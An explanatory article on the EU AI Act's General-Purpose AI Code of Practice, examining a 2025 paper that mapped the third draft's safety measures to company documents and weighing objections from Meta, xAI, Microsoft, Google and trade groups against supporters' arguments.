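# Mick Yang's Code of Practice mapping and the dispute over the burdens of the EU AI Act

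## What did Mick Yang and his co-authors compare?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with part of the European Union's AI Act. The Code covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in 2024 and 2025, producing three drafts before the final version. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched AI companies' public documents for passages relevant to each measure in the third draft's safety and security section.

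Several companies objected that the Code was too burdensome. The burden on each company depends partly on how much of the Code it was already doing, and the mapping paper gathers published evidence on that.

### The law behind the Code

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, which the Act calls a "provider". A provider must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. It must also supply information to firms that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Open-source providers are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform other firms, unless their model carries systemic risk.

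Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The test is partly arithmetic. As the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Code, the law presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of individual calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties under *Article 55*. They must:

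- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities;
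- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act states each duty in a single clause. Those clauses don't specify how strong a company's security has to be, or whether outsiders have to do any of the testing. The Code is meant to supply such detail. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are meant for all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55, so it matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, other companies may sign it too if they specify which of their models they will hold to it.

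### What a signature brings

Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under the Act as signatories, but must show by other adequate means that they fulfil them. The Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, while other companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission also expects companies that do not sign to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's.

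A provider can leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit for that part of the law. The list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and a separate note that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

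Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request, appears. Only compliance with a harmonised standard gives them a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators will assume they comply, and only to the extent that the standard covers the duties in question. Some commentators have overstated the Code's legal benefit. Henry Papadatos, for example, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies following the Code gain a presumption of conformity with both articles.

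The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. That wording would also fit a presumption of compliance, since an authority can rebut one, but the Act attaches the presumption to standards and gives codes something weaker. The difference may be small in everyday supervision, because the Commission has said that it will look mainly at adherence. Still, a company weighing the cost of the Code gets a simpler way to make its case by signing, with no guarantee that the AI Office will accept that case.

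### From the first draft to the final Code

Drafting began in July 2024, shortly before the AI Act entered into force on 1 August. The first draft came out on 14 November and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). It gave the week of 17 February 2025 as the likely date of the third draft, which appeared on 11 March. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still gave May as the expected date of the final text, and the Act had set the date as 2 May. The experts delivered the final Code on 10 July, when the Commission published *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

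According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, found on 1 August 2025 that the Code was an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply the next day.

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could not enforce the AI Act's obligations on model providers, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. According to the Commission's note on *enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information, require a provider to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers,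 reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December 2026).

### The text under comparison

The mapping paper predates this enforcement and examines the March 2025 version of the Code. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) was divided into commitments, which are general duties, and measures, which are specific actions under them. Two commitments, on documentation and copyright, applied to all providers. Sixteen more, numbered II.1 to II.16, applied only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed that there would be few such providers. The drafters removed the preliminary performance indicators that had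 appeared in the second draft and tightened the reporting duties instead.

| Commitment | What a signatory would undertake |
|---|---|
| II.1 Framework | Adopt and apply a safety and security framework that details how the company assesses, reduces and governs systemic risk |
| II.2 Whole lifecycle | Assess risk at appropriate points in a model's life, beginning during development |
| II.3 Identification | Select and describe the risks significant enough for further work |
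| II.4 Analysis | Study the severity and probability of those risks, using state-of-the-art model evaluations among other methods |
| II.5 Acceptance | Compare the results with criteria fixed in advance, and use the comparison in deciding whether to proceed |
| II.6 Safety | Build in proportionate, state-of-the-art technical safeguards |
| II.7 Security | Protect unreleased model weights from well-resourced non-state attackers and from insiders, at least to the "SL3" level defined by the research organisation RAND |
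| II.8 Model reports | Report to the AI Office on each model, with the results of the risk assessment and the reasons for releasing it |
| II.9 Adequacy | Check whether the framework is good enough, and update it |
| II.10 Responsibility | Assign responsibility and resources for managing risk, and promote a healthy risk culture |
| II.11 External assessors | Obtain independent outside assessment before release, unless the model counts as sufficiently safe, and make further outside assessment possible afterwards |
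| II.12 Incidents | Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities |
| II.13 Non-retaliation | Refrain from punishing workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks |
| II.14 Notifications | Tell the AI Office when a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and how the company is implementing the Code |
| II.15 Documentation | Keep records of the information relevant under the Act and the Code |
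| II.16 Public transparency | Publish what the public needs to understand the risks, where this is necessary for assessing or reducing them |

The list includes evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities, which a company might well describe in public for its own reasons. It also includes notifying the AI Office, but the Act's rules on these models did not yet apply in March 2025, so a company's existing documents could offer at most a parallel.

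The drafters also set themselves a test of proportionality, under which a measure should be suitable and necessary for its purpose and should not impose a burden "excessive in relation to the end sought". Evidence that companies were already doing something similar is relevant to that test but cannot settle it alone, because a common practice may still be costly or do little for safety.

### The authors

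Lily Stelling is the first of the paper's eight authors and Mick Yang the second. The other six, in alphabetical order, are Siméon Campos, Michael Chen, Ze Shen Chin, Ariel Gil, Rokas Gipiškis and Leon Staufer. LawAI's profile *Mick Yang* describes the paper as a report made with METR, SaferAI and AI Standards Lab, three organisations that work on AI evaluation, risk management and standardisation.

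Yang has a law degree from Oxford and a master's in computer science from the University of Pennsylvania. In MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Yang researched model evaluations and related policies, including companies' safety frameworks and the AI Act. After a summer fellowship in EU law at LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, Yang joined the AI safety organisation FAR.AI as a technical policy researcher. According to the FAR.AI profile *Mick Yang*, Yang's work there connects adversarial testing with policy.

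### How the comparison worked

This account of the mapping paper's method and findings is based on a summary that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published on 11 July 2025.

For each measure under Commitments II.1 to II.16, Yang and his co-authors searched companies' public documents for relevant passages and recorded the excerpts they found. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The documents included safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them, and model cards, which companies typically publish with a new model to describe its abilities, limits and testing.

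For external assessors, for example, such a search would turn up a model card that mentions testing by an outside group, or a framework in which a company promises it. Companies usually use a model card to report what they did with one model, and a framework mostly to state what they intend to do with their models in general. Stelling and colleagues were interested in both, since they set out to compare the draft with companies' "current commitments and practices".

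Collecting excerpts, unlike scoring companies, lets anyone who doubts a match read the company's words next to the measure and judge. But it also limits the comparison to what companies chose to publish, so a laboratory that had strict internal security but published little about it would barely appear.

### What the authors found

For most of the measures in the third draft, Yang and his co-authors found relevant quotes in the documents of at least five companies. Since several companies had already written something related about themselves, it is hard to maintain that the drafters invented most of the safety section without regard to the industry.

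This is still a modest claim, because five of more than a dozen companies is a minority, and the five may differ from one measure to the next. A relevant quote may also fall well short of what a measure would require. The overlap is also unsurprising, since the drafters of the third draft wrote that "industry best practice" and the providers' own experience had informed their work. Some of the measures presumably resemble company documents because the drafters had read them.

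Stelling and colleagues said they aimed to inform the discussion between regulators and providers by highlighting evidence of precedent. They did not intend the paper to indicate legal compliance, so a matching quote for every measure would not by itself mean that a company had met its duties under Article 55. They also took no position on whether the Code or any company's policy was good.

The comparison covers the third draft of the Code, which was four months old when the summary appeared. Readers could assume it covers the final Code, because the summary is dated one day after that version, when companies were deciding whether to sign. (The date comes from the Oxford page, and the authors may have finished their work earlier.) Between the two versions, the drafters condensed eighteen commitments into twelve. A quote that matched a measure in March might match the July version of that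 measure better or worse, or the measure might have no successor, so the result can't be applied to the final Code without checking each measure again.

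## What did Meta, xAI and other companies object to?

A company can object to a measure in the Code because the AI Act does not require it, because companies do not do it or do not know how to, or because it costs too much. Critics in 2025 often combined these complaints, although each needs different evidence. A lawyer could check whether a measure exceeds the Act by comparing the two texts. The mapping paper is useful for judging whether a measure exceeds what companies already do. It is less useful for judging cost, because Stelling and colleagues collected quotes, not figures for money or staff time. Still, a company that already does something similar will presumably spend less to comply.

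One of Microsoft's objections combined legal and practical complaints. The third draft would have required companies to record and report "near-misses", roughly events that could have become serious incidents but did not. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Microsoft asked the drafters to make this voluntary. It argued that the Act covers only confirmed incidents, that the scope of "near-miss" was unclear, and that companies should spend their limited resources on the incidents that matter most. If the mapping paper showed that several companies already track near-misses, that would weaken the complaint about the unclear term, and perhaps slightly weaken the one about resources, but it would not affect Microsoft's reading of the Act.

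### Objections that the Code exceeds the Act

Meta refused to sign the Code mainly on legal grounds. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He said Meta would not sign because the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

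Neither reason concerns what AI companies do in practice. Even if every large developer already had the kind of safety framework the Code asks for, Kaplan could still reply that the Act does not require Meta to have one, and that a voluntary document is the wrong place to create that duty. The overlap that Stelling and colleagues found between the third draft and companies' documents therefore does not answer Meta's objections.

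Companies' practice is somewhat relevant to the legal question where the Act refers to it. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, which are hard to identify without looking at what the leading companies do. A measure that describes a common testing method is therefore easier to defend as a reading of Article 55 than one without precedent. But Kaplan names no measure in the passages that Kroet and Bloomberg Law quote, so there is nothing specific to check.

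Five months earlier, Meta had objected on different grounds. At a company event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, Kaplan said Meta opposed signing the future Code, according to Stieffatre (2025) in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*, published by Agence Europe. He called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". The claim that Meta had come out against the Code by February is therefore correct, although the Code was then in its second draft. One day after the final Code appeared in July, however, Meta still said it wanted to study the text before deciding, according to Stieffatre in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*.

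Evidence about companies' practices could test the claim that the draft was "infeasible". If other companies were already doing what it described, it was feasible at least for them. By July, as far as the press reports show, Kaplan was relying on the legal objection instead.

The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, set out the legal complaint in more detail. After the third draft, the association's policy blog carried the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, which described the AI Act as "the only relevant benchmark for success". On that view the mapping paper is beside the point. The post listed measures that in CCIA's opinion had no basis in the Act:

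- duties during the development of a model, although many models never reach the market;
- detailed instructions for setting up a company's evaluation teams;
- evaluations that take account of how other firms might build the model into their products, which its developer often cannot see;
- compulsory external assessment, which according to CCIA the legislators had considered and rejected;
- new ways for copyright holders to keep their work out of text and data mining, without any involvement of AI developers.

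The Code is meant to supply detail, so almost any useful version will contain things that are not in the Act. CCIA would therefore have to show that the instructions on evaluation teams are more than a reasonable way of spelling out the duty to evaluate. The objection about external assessment is more serious, because drafters who restore something that legislators rejected are no longer just filling in detail.

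CCIA kept to its position when the final version came out. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement dated 10 July, its senior policy manager Boniface de Champris acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but said that key parts of the Code still went beyond the Act's "agreed scope and objectives". He thought the copyright section had become worse because it now included a complaints mechanism, specific requirements for search engines and a vague process for developing new opt-outs. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, was more favourable. Stieffatre quotes its policy director, Hadrien Valembois, as welcoming "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act" and more flexibility in how companies comply.

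### xAI's partial signature

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, divided the Code in two. On 31 July 2025 it announced on X that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. Reuters carried the statement in Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company described the copyright provisions as "clearly" an over-reach, and said that other parts of the Act and the Code contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

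xAI directed part of this complaint at the Act itself. A company that dislikes the Act's rules on documentation or copyright does not escape them by leaving a chapter unsigned. According to the European Commission, xAI has to demonstrate that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations "via alternative adequate means", like any company that has not signed.

The mapping paper covers the subject of only one chapter of the Code, the safety chapter that xAI accepted. Even a perfect match between that chapter and industry practice would therefore not have addressed xAI's objections, or much of what Google and CCIA disliked. xAI's signature is some evidence that a company hostile to the rest of the Code could accept the safety chapter. It is weak evidence about the burden, though, because a company with a systemic-risk model has to satisfy Article 55 anyway and may have found the chapter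 the easier way to do so.

### Objections about what companies do or can do

Microsoft is the best source for claims about practice. It sent Germany's economics ministry *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* on 10 February 2025 and a paper on the third draft on 8 April. The German parliament's lobby register lists Microsoft as the sender of both in Microsoft Deutschland's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026).

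The second draft would have had companies give external evaluators generous time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access to models on request. In February Microsoft objected that this went "far beyond" the industry norm, which it said was to give access to a few selected assessors, under strict guidelines and with protections for security and confidentiality. Readers can check this claim against companies' public statements on external testing.

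Three of the objections in the April paper concern whether companies can sensibly do what the draft described.

**Staff qualifications.** The draft described the qualifications that members of a company's model evaluation teams should have, and Microsoft cited a PhD as an example. Microsoft argued that no standard exists for measuring whether someone is ready to evaluate a model, so the draft favoured one type of assessor without evidence that this type does better work. It also said that the draft misdescribed large companies, where researchers may design an evaluation and security engineers may run it.

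Microsoft objected to the early adequacy assessments in Measure II.9.2. Within four weeks of first notifying the AI Office about a model, a company would have had to send the office its capability forecasts, the systemic risks it expected and its plans for dealing with them. Microsoft said this would usually fall before the end of training, and before the later stages of training and testing that reveal most about a model's risks, so the assessment would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". Microsoft thought the safety framework, which applies throughout development, and the report due when a model goes on the market would work better.

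The draft listed harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that companies must assess. Microsoft objected that manipulation depends heavily on the product built around a model, so a developer cannot measure it well by testing the model alone, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. It proposed moving manipulation to a list of factors that companies would be encouraged to consider. The Disruptive Competition Project made a similar point. These objections seem to have had little effect, since Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) still lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

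Microsoft also asked the drafters to limit multilingual testing to the languages a company claims to support, instead of all major European languages. It cited a lack of suitable data, which it called a "known, cross-industry limitation".

The mapping paper can help assess these objections, within limits. If several companies had published early risk forecasts for unfinished models, Microsoft would find it harder to maintain that nobody can produce a useful one. But a company may not have carried out what its safety framework promises, and a test mentioned in a model card may not have measured the right thing. Microsoft's doubt about manipulation is of the second kind, since other developers might all test for it and still get results of little value.

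Industry precedent can even count against the Code. In February Microsoft warned that the second draft was "locking in rapidly evolving safety and security practices". Its example was a rule that would have committed companies to spending a fixed percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment, which would reward current methods and discourage the development of automated ones. If Microsoft is right, it is a concern that the Code closely matches what companies did in 2025, because those methods may be out of date a year later. The April paper did not repeat the complaint about engineering hours, and by then the drafters had removed the preliminary performance indicators.

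### Objections about cost

Most of the complaints about burden in these papers concern staff time. Microsoft wrote in February that reports every six months would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources" into redundant paperwork. Google's German subsidiary made a similar complaint in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper on the second draft, which the lobby register attaches to Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). It said the reports would keep essential staff away from the core business, and the performance indicators would distract them from "real model safety".

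This is a stronger argument than a complaint about expense alone, because it implies that the Code could make models less safe. But neither company said how many people would work on the reports or for how long. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the reports would significantly reduce safety work or just take a few weeks to write. A company that already publishes long model cards has presumably done part of the work. The mapping paper can show which companies have done this, but not how much more effort they would need to turn a public document into a report that satisfies the AI Office.

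Google made all three complaints in its paper. It accused the drafters of reviving ideas that legislators had rejected, and under the heading "Scope Creep" it objected to measures that in its view lacked a legal basis. It called some of the requested information about training data "technically infeasible" to provide. It also objected to the burden of disclosure, including the risk to trade secrets, and proposed that companies report ranges instead of exact figures. Google nevertheless announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, said that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. He added that slower approvals, exposed trade secrets and departures from EU copyright law could still "chill" the development of models in Europe (Euronews, 2025).

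CCIA's De Champris argued that the final Code still placed a "disproportionate burden" on providers and left signatories worse off than companies that do not sign. Signatories are worse off only if the Code demands more than the Act, so this argument depends on CCIA's reading of the law. Where the two demand the same, a company that does not sign must do the same work and also explain to the AI Office how its own methods comply. Evidence that companies already follow a measure would reduce the competitive disadvantage but not remove it.

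The most prominent appeal for relief came from outside the large American AI companies. On 3 July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance of European businesses led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published an open letter to the Commission. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported that 46 top executives signed it, from companies such as Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. Some signatories headed forums and associations rather than companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The initiative's website now shows 58 names.

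The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later, and on those for high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines largely by their use, for example in recruitment. They wrote that companies needed time to prepare and the Commission needed time to simplify the rules. They also pointed out that the Code had still not appeared. The final version came out a week later, so the letter can't be read as criticism of its measures. Comparing those measures with industry practice also does little to address the signatories' main complaint, that the rules are late and overlap.

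Kaplan's July statement blurred the difference between Meta's objection and that of the European chief executives. Kaplan said that Meta shared the concerns of "these businesses" that "this over-reach" would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe, and Kroet reports the remark in connection with criticism from technology companies and the chief executives. In their letter, the executives had asked for time and simpler rules, but they did not claim that the Code exceeds the Act.

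The companies got part of what they wanted. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that officials were discussing when companies should implement the Code, with the end of 2025 as one possibility (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). But the Commission was not ready to offer a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned, while Xinhua reports that the EU has postponed some of the high-risk rules until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The high-risk delay was probably the more valuable part of the request for an airline or a carmaker, whereas a company like Mistral, which builds general-purpose models, had more to gain from a delay to the general-purpose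 duties.

### Who signed

Besides Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Commission's list in September 2026 had 16 companies that had signed the whole Code: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. An earlier version of the Commission's page had 28 names. Eight of those, including Lawise and Humane Technology, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has been added.

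Several critics signed the Code, including Google and Microsoft, which had raised two sets of objections. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, whose heads had asked for the two-year pause, also signed. These companies may have found the final text better than the drafts, or may have preferred an imperfect Code to making their own case to the AI Office. The number of signatories also doesn't show that companies find the safety measures acceptable, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

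Meta has not changed its position on the Code. Its German subsidiary still called for revising the Code and the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models when it updated a lobby register entry, *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI*, on 29 June 2026 (Facebook Germany, 2026). In its general register entry of the same date, Facebook Germany (2026) also asked for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

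A month later Meta signed a separate code of practice under the Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and the European Commission (2026) names it among the prominent signatories. This did not reverse Meta's earlier decision, because the new code supports the Act's rules on telling people that content comes from AI, not the duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk that the General-Purpose AI Code covers (PPC Land, 2026). Meta evidently does not object in principle to signing a voluntary code under the Act, though on this occasion too it warned about "additional regulatory complexity for providers".

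## How did supporters of the Code use comparisons with industry practice?

Supporters of the Code answered the companies partly by pointing to existing industry practice, but they disagreed about what that practice was. Some wrote that the leading developers already largely followed the practices in the Code, which made it hard to call the Code unworkable. Others thought that companies were cutting back on safety or had never done enough. How closely industry practice matched the Code depends a good deal on whether one counts the subjects that companies' documents mention or judges how much they promise on each.

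### The argument that companies already do much of this

In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, published on 10 July 2025, hours before the final Code, Caroli and Uuk (2025) urged the Commission not to delay the rules. Laura Caroli had advised a member of the European Parliament on AI policy, and Risto Uuk heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that took part in the drafting. They argued that the strictest rules applied to only a few companies, many of which already followed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and had published safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. They concluded that the rules "reflect what many companies already do". They conceded that companies could improve on transparency and copyright, but attributed this to a lack of will.

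Caroli and Uuk do not name the mapping paper, but they make the same kind of comparison. In that paper, Stelling and colleagues found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most measures. Caroli and Uuk's test is much coarser, because it gives a company credit for having a framework, whatever the framework contains.

Caroli and Uuk also wrote that the Frontier Model Forum had acknowledged during the Paris summit that the Code largely corresponds to industry best practices. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its acknowledgement would carry more weight than the same opinion from a campaigner. But Caroli and Uuk do not quote the Forum, so the claim rests on their account. In a progress update before the summit, the Forum reported that all its members had signed the Seoul commitments, which confirms the point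 about frameworks but not the claim about the Code. The European Commission did say at the time of the summit that the Code was "aligning with emerging industry best practices", but the Commission was promoting the Code.

Whatever the Forum said in Paris must have been about the second draft. That same week, Microsoft, a member of the Forum, complained that this draft's rules on external evaluators exceeded the industry norm. The two statements could both be true, since a draft may match common practice in most places and exceed it in a few.

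The claim about frameworks holds up fairly well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that six companies that had promised a framework in Seoul still had not published one, including Mistral AI, which had signed the Code.

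That study, which Lily Stelling worked on at SaferAI after the mapping paper, contains a more careful version of the feasibility argument. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion gave 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying what its competitors had already put in writing. The researchers argue that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against the claim that the measure is impractical or premature.

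However, the 54% is the score of a hypothetical company that combines the best score on each criterion. On 16 of the 65 criteria, that score came from outside the five leading developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note that these other companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. The scores also do not measure compliance with the Code, because the criteria are not the Code's, although some are similar.

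The combined score also varied by subject. It was 75% for governance, where companies can borrow committees, risk officers and internal audits from banking or aviation, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, where the researchers suggest some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. Companies have a better case for objecting to estimating the probability of a catastrophe, since none of the twelve frameworks contained such estimates, than for objecting to appointing a risk officer, since they can look at how another company did it.

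### The argument that voluntary practice is slipping

On 25 June 2025 more than forty academics and organisations, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They said major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing around model releases", as quoted in CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. They wanted compulsory third-party testing for models with systemic risk and a procedure for updating the Code, including in emergencies. They also wanted more enforcement staff, with 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 in the wider AI Office.

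According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, the same letter described most of the Code's duties as overlapping with existing industry practices. The two claims are consistent if companies' testing had become less thorough by mid-2025. A company that has cut back on testing has shown that it is able to test. But it presumably cut back to save time or money, so a rule requiring it to resume would take more of one or the other.

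The signatories also answered the complaint about burden by arguing that weaker rules for large developers would shift the burden of complying with the AI Act to start-ups and other small companies. They presumably meant firms that build products on another company's model and would have to check what its developer had not checked.

Neither CAIDP nor CADE reports what evidence the signatories had for the decline in testing. Later evidence also suggests a decline, but it mostly concerns written promises. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling, Murray and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened some commitments. In February 2025 xAI promised external testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's new framework let it justify releasing a model partly by how little risk the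 model added compared with competitors' models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text without changing what it does, or may have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed. They also give one example of a broken promise, xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without a model card after it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

Research on companies' earlier voluntary commitments gives some support to the case for binding rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept these commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, which the Code's safety chapter covers.

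Such revisions also make comparisons go out of date. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a table comparing the final Code's governance measures with eight companies' documents. For Google DeepMind, it lists three internal councils that review the company's response plans, citing version 2.0 of the company's framework. Version 3.0, which had replaced it in September, mentions only an "appropriate governance function". A reader who takes the entry as current would credit Google DeepMind with a commitment its framework no longer contains. The quotes in the mapping paper are even older.

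Paul Nemitz, a retired Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, also wanted the Commission to stand firm. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), they objected that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few large American companies, and that these companies were using the threat of not signing to weaken it. They did not argue that safety practice was getting worse.

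Nemitz and Oueslati compared the companies' complaints with how businesses had behaved under earlier laws, a pattern they called "complain, then comply". Google once said that it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers protested against stricter emission limits and then met them. These examples are a reason to discount a company's claim that a rule is infeasible. However, they do not show that compliance was cheap, and two examples picked to make a point cannot show how often such warnings are right. The Code later became a partial example of the same pattern, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) observed in August that many companies had protested and then signed.

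The lobbying complicates the claim that the Code resembles existing practice. Caroli and Uuk report that the drafters held workshops only for model providers, to discuss which measures were feasible, and that the Code became much weaker during drafting. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argued that providers had won "important concessions" and so had "no excuse" for not following the Code. That is a fair reply to a company that still calls the Code unworkable. But if the drafters removed measures that companies were unwilling to take, the Code overlaps with industry practice partly because of the lobbying that supporters deplored.

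### The argument that the Code improves on practice

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote approvingly in July that the Safety and Security chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Microsoft had said nearly the same of one part of the second draft, but as a complaint.

CSET cited recent assessments that found almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept, so each could put off that decision until a model was ready and commercial interests were pressing. It also noted that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism. The Code requires companies to set measurable risk limits in advance, though they still choose the limits.

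Henry Papadatos of SaferAI gave a more detailed list in AI Frontiers two days after the final Code came out. These are the main advances he saw:

- Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. No company's framework covered all four thoroughly. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control.
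- They must work out the ways in which a model could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Most companies only checked whether a model's abilities had passed a threshold.
- Independent outsiders must evaluate models in addition to the company's own staff.
- Companies must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days.

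Papadatos also counted public summaries of frameworks and model reports as an advance, but this was too generous. CSET points out that companies have to publish the summaries only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act itself requires little public disclosure from model developers, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). If companies have scaled back transparency, as the June letter claimed, the Code will mostly restore it for the AI Office rather than the public.

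Some of Papadatos's comparisons have held up better than others. In the later SaferAI study, Google DeepMind's framework covered all four kinds of risk, even though the company had loosened some of its wording. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues still found no company that published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified.

Papadatos thanked Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos, two authors of the mapping paper, for feedback on his article. It may seem odd that people who had just collected industry precedents for the Code also helped with an article on how far it exceeded industry practice. But the two fit together, since a relevant passage may promise much less than the Code asks. Papadatos himself described the required framework and model report as similar to documents that companies already had. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, took much the same view: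 the required framework mirrors existing company policies, but adds detail, such as risk thresholds set in advance, and is tied to enforceable law. (Ema Prović works at the AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity.)

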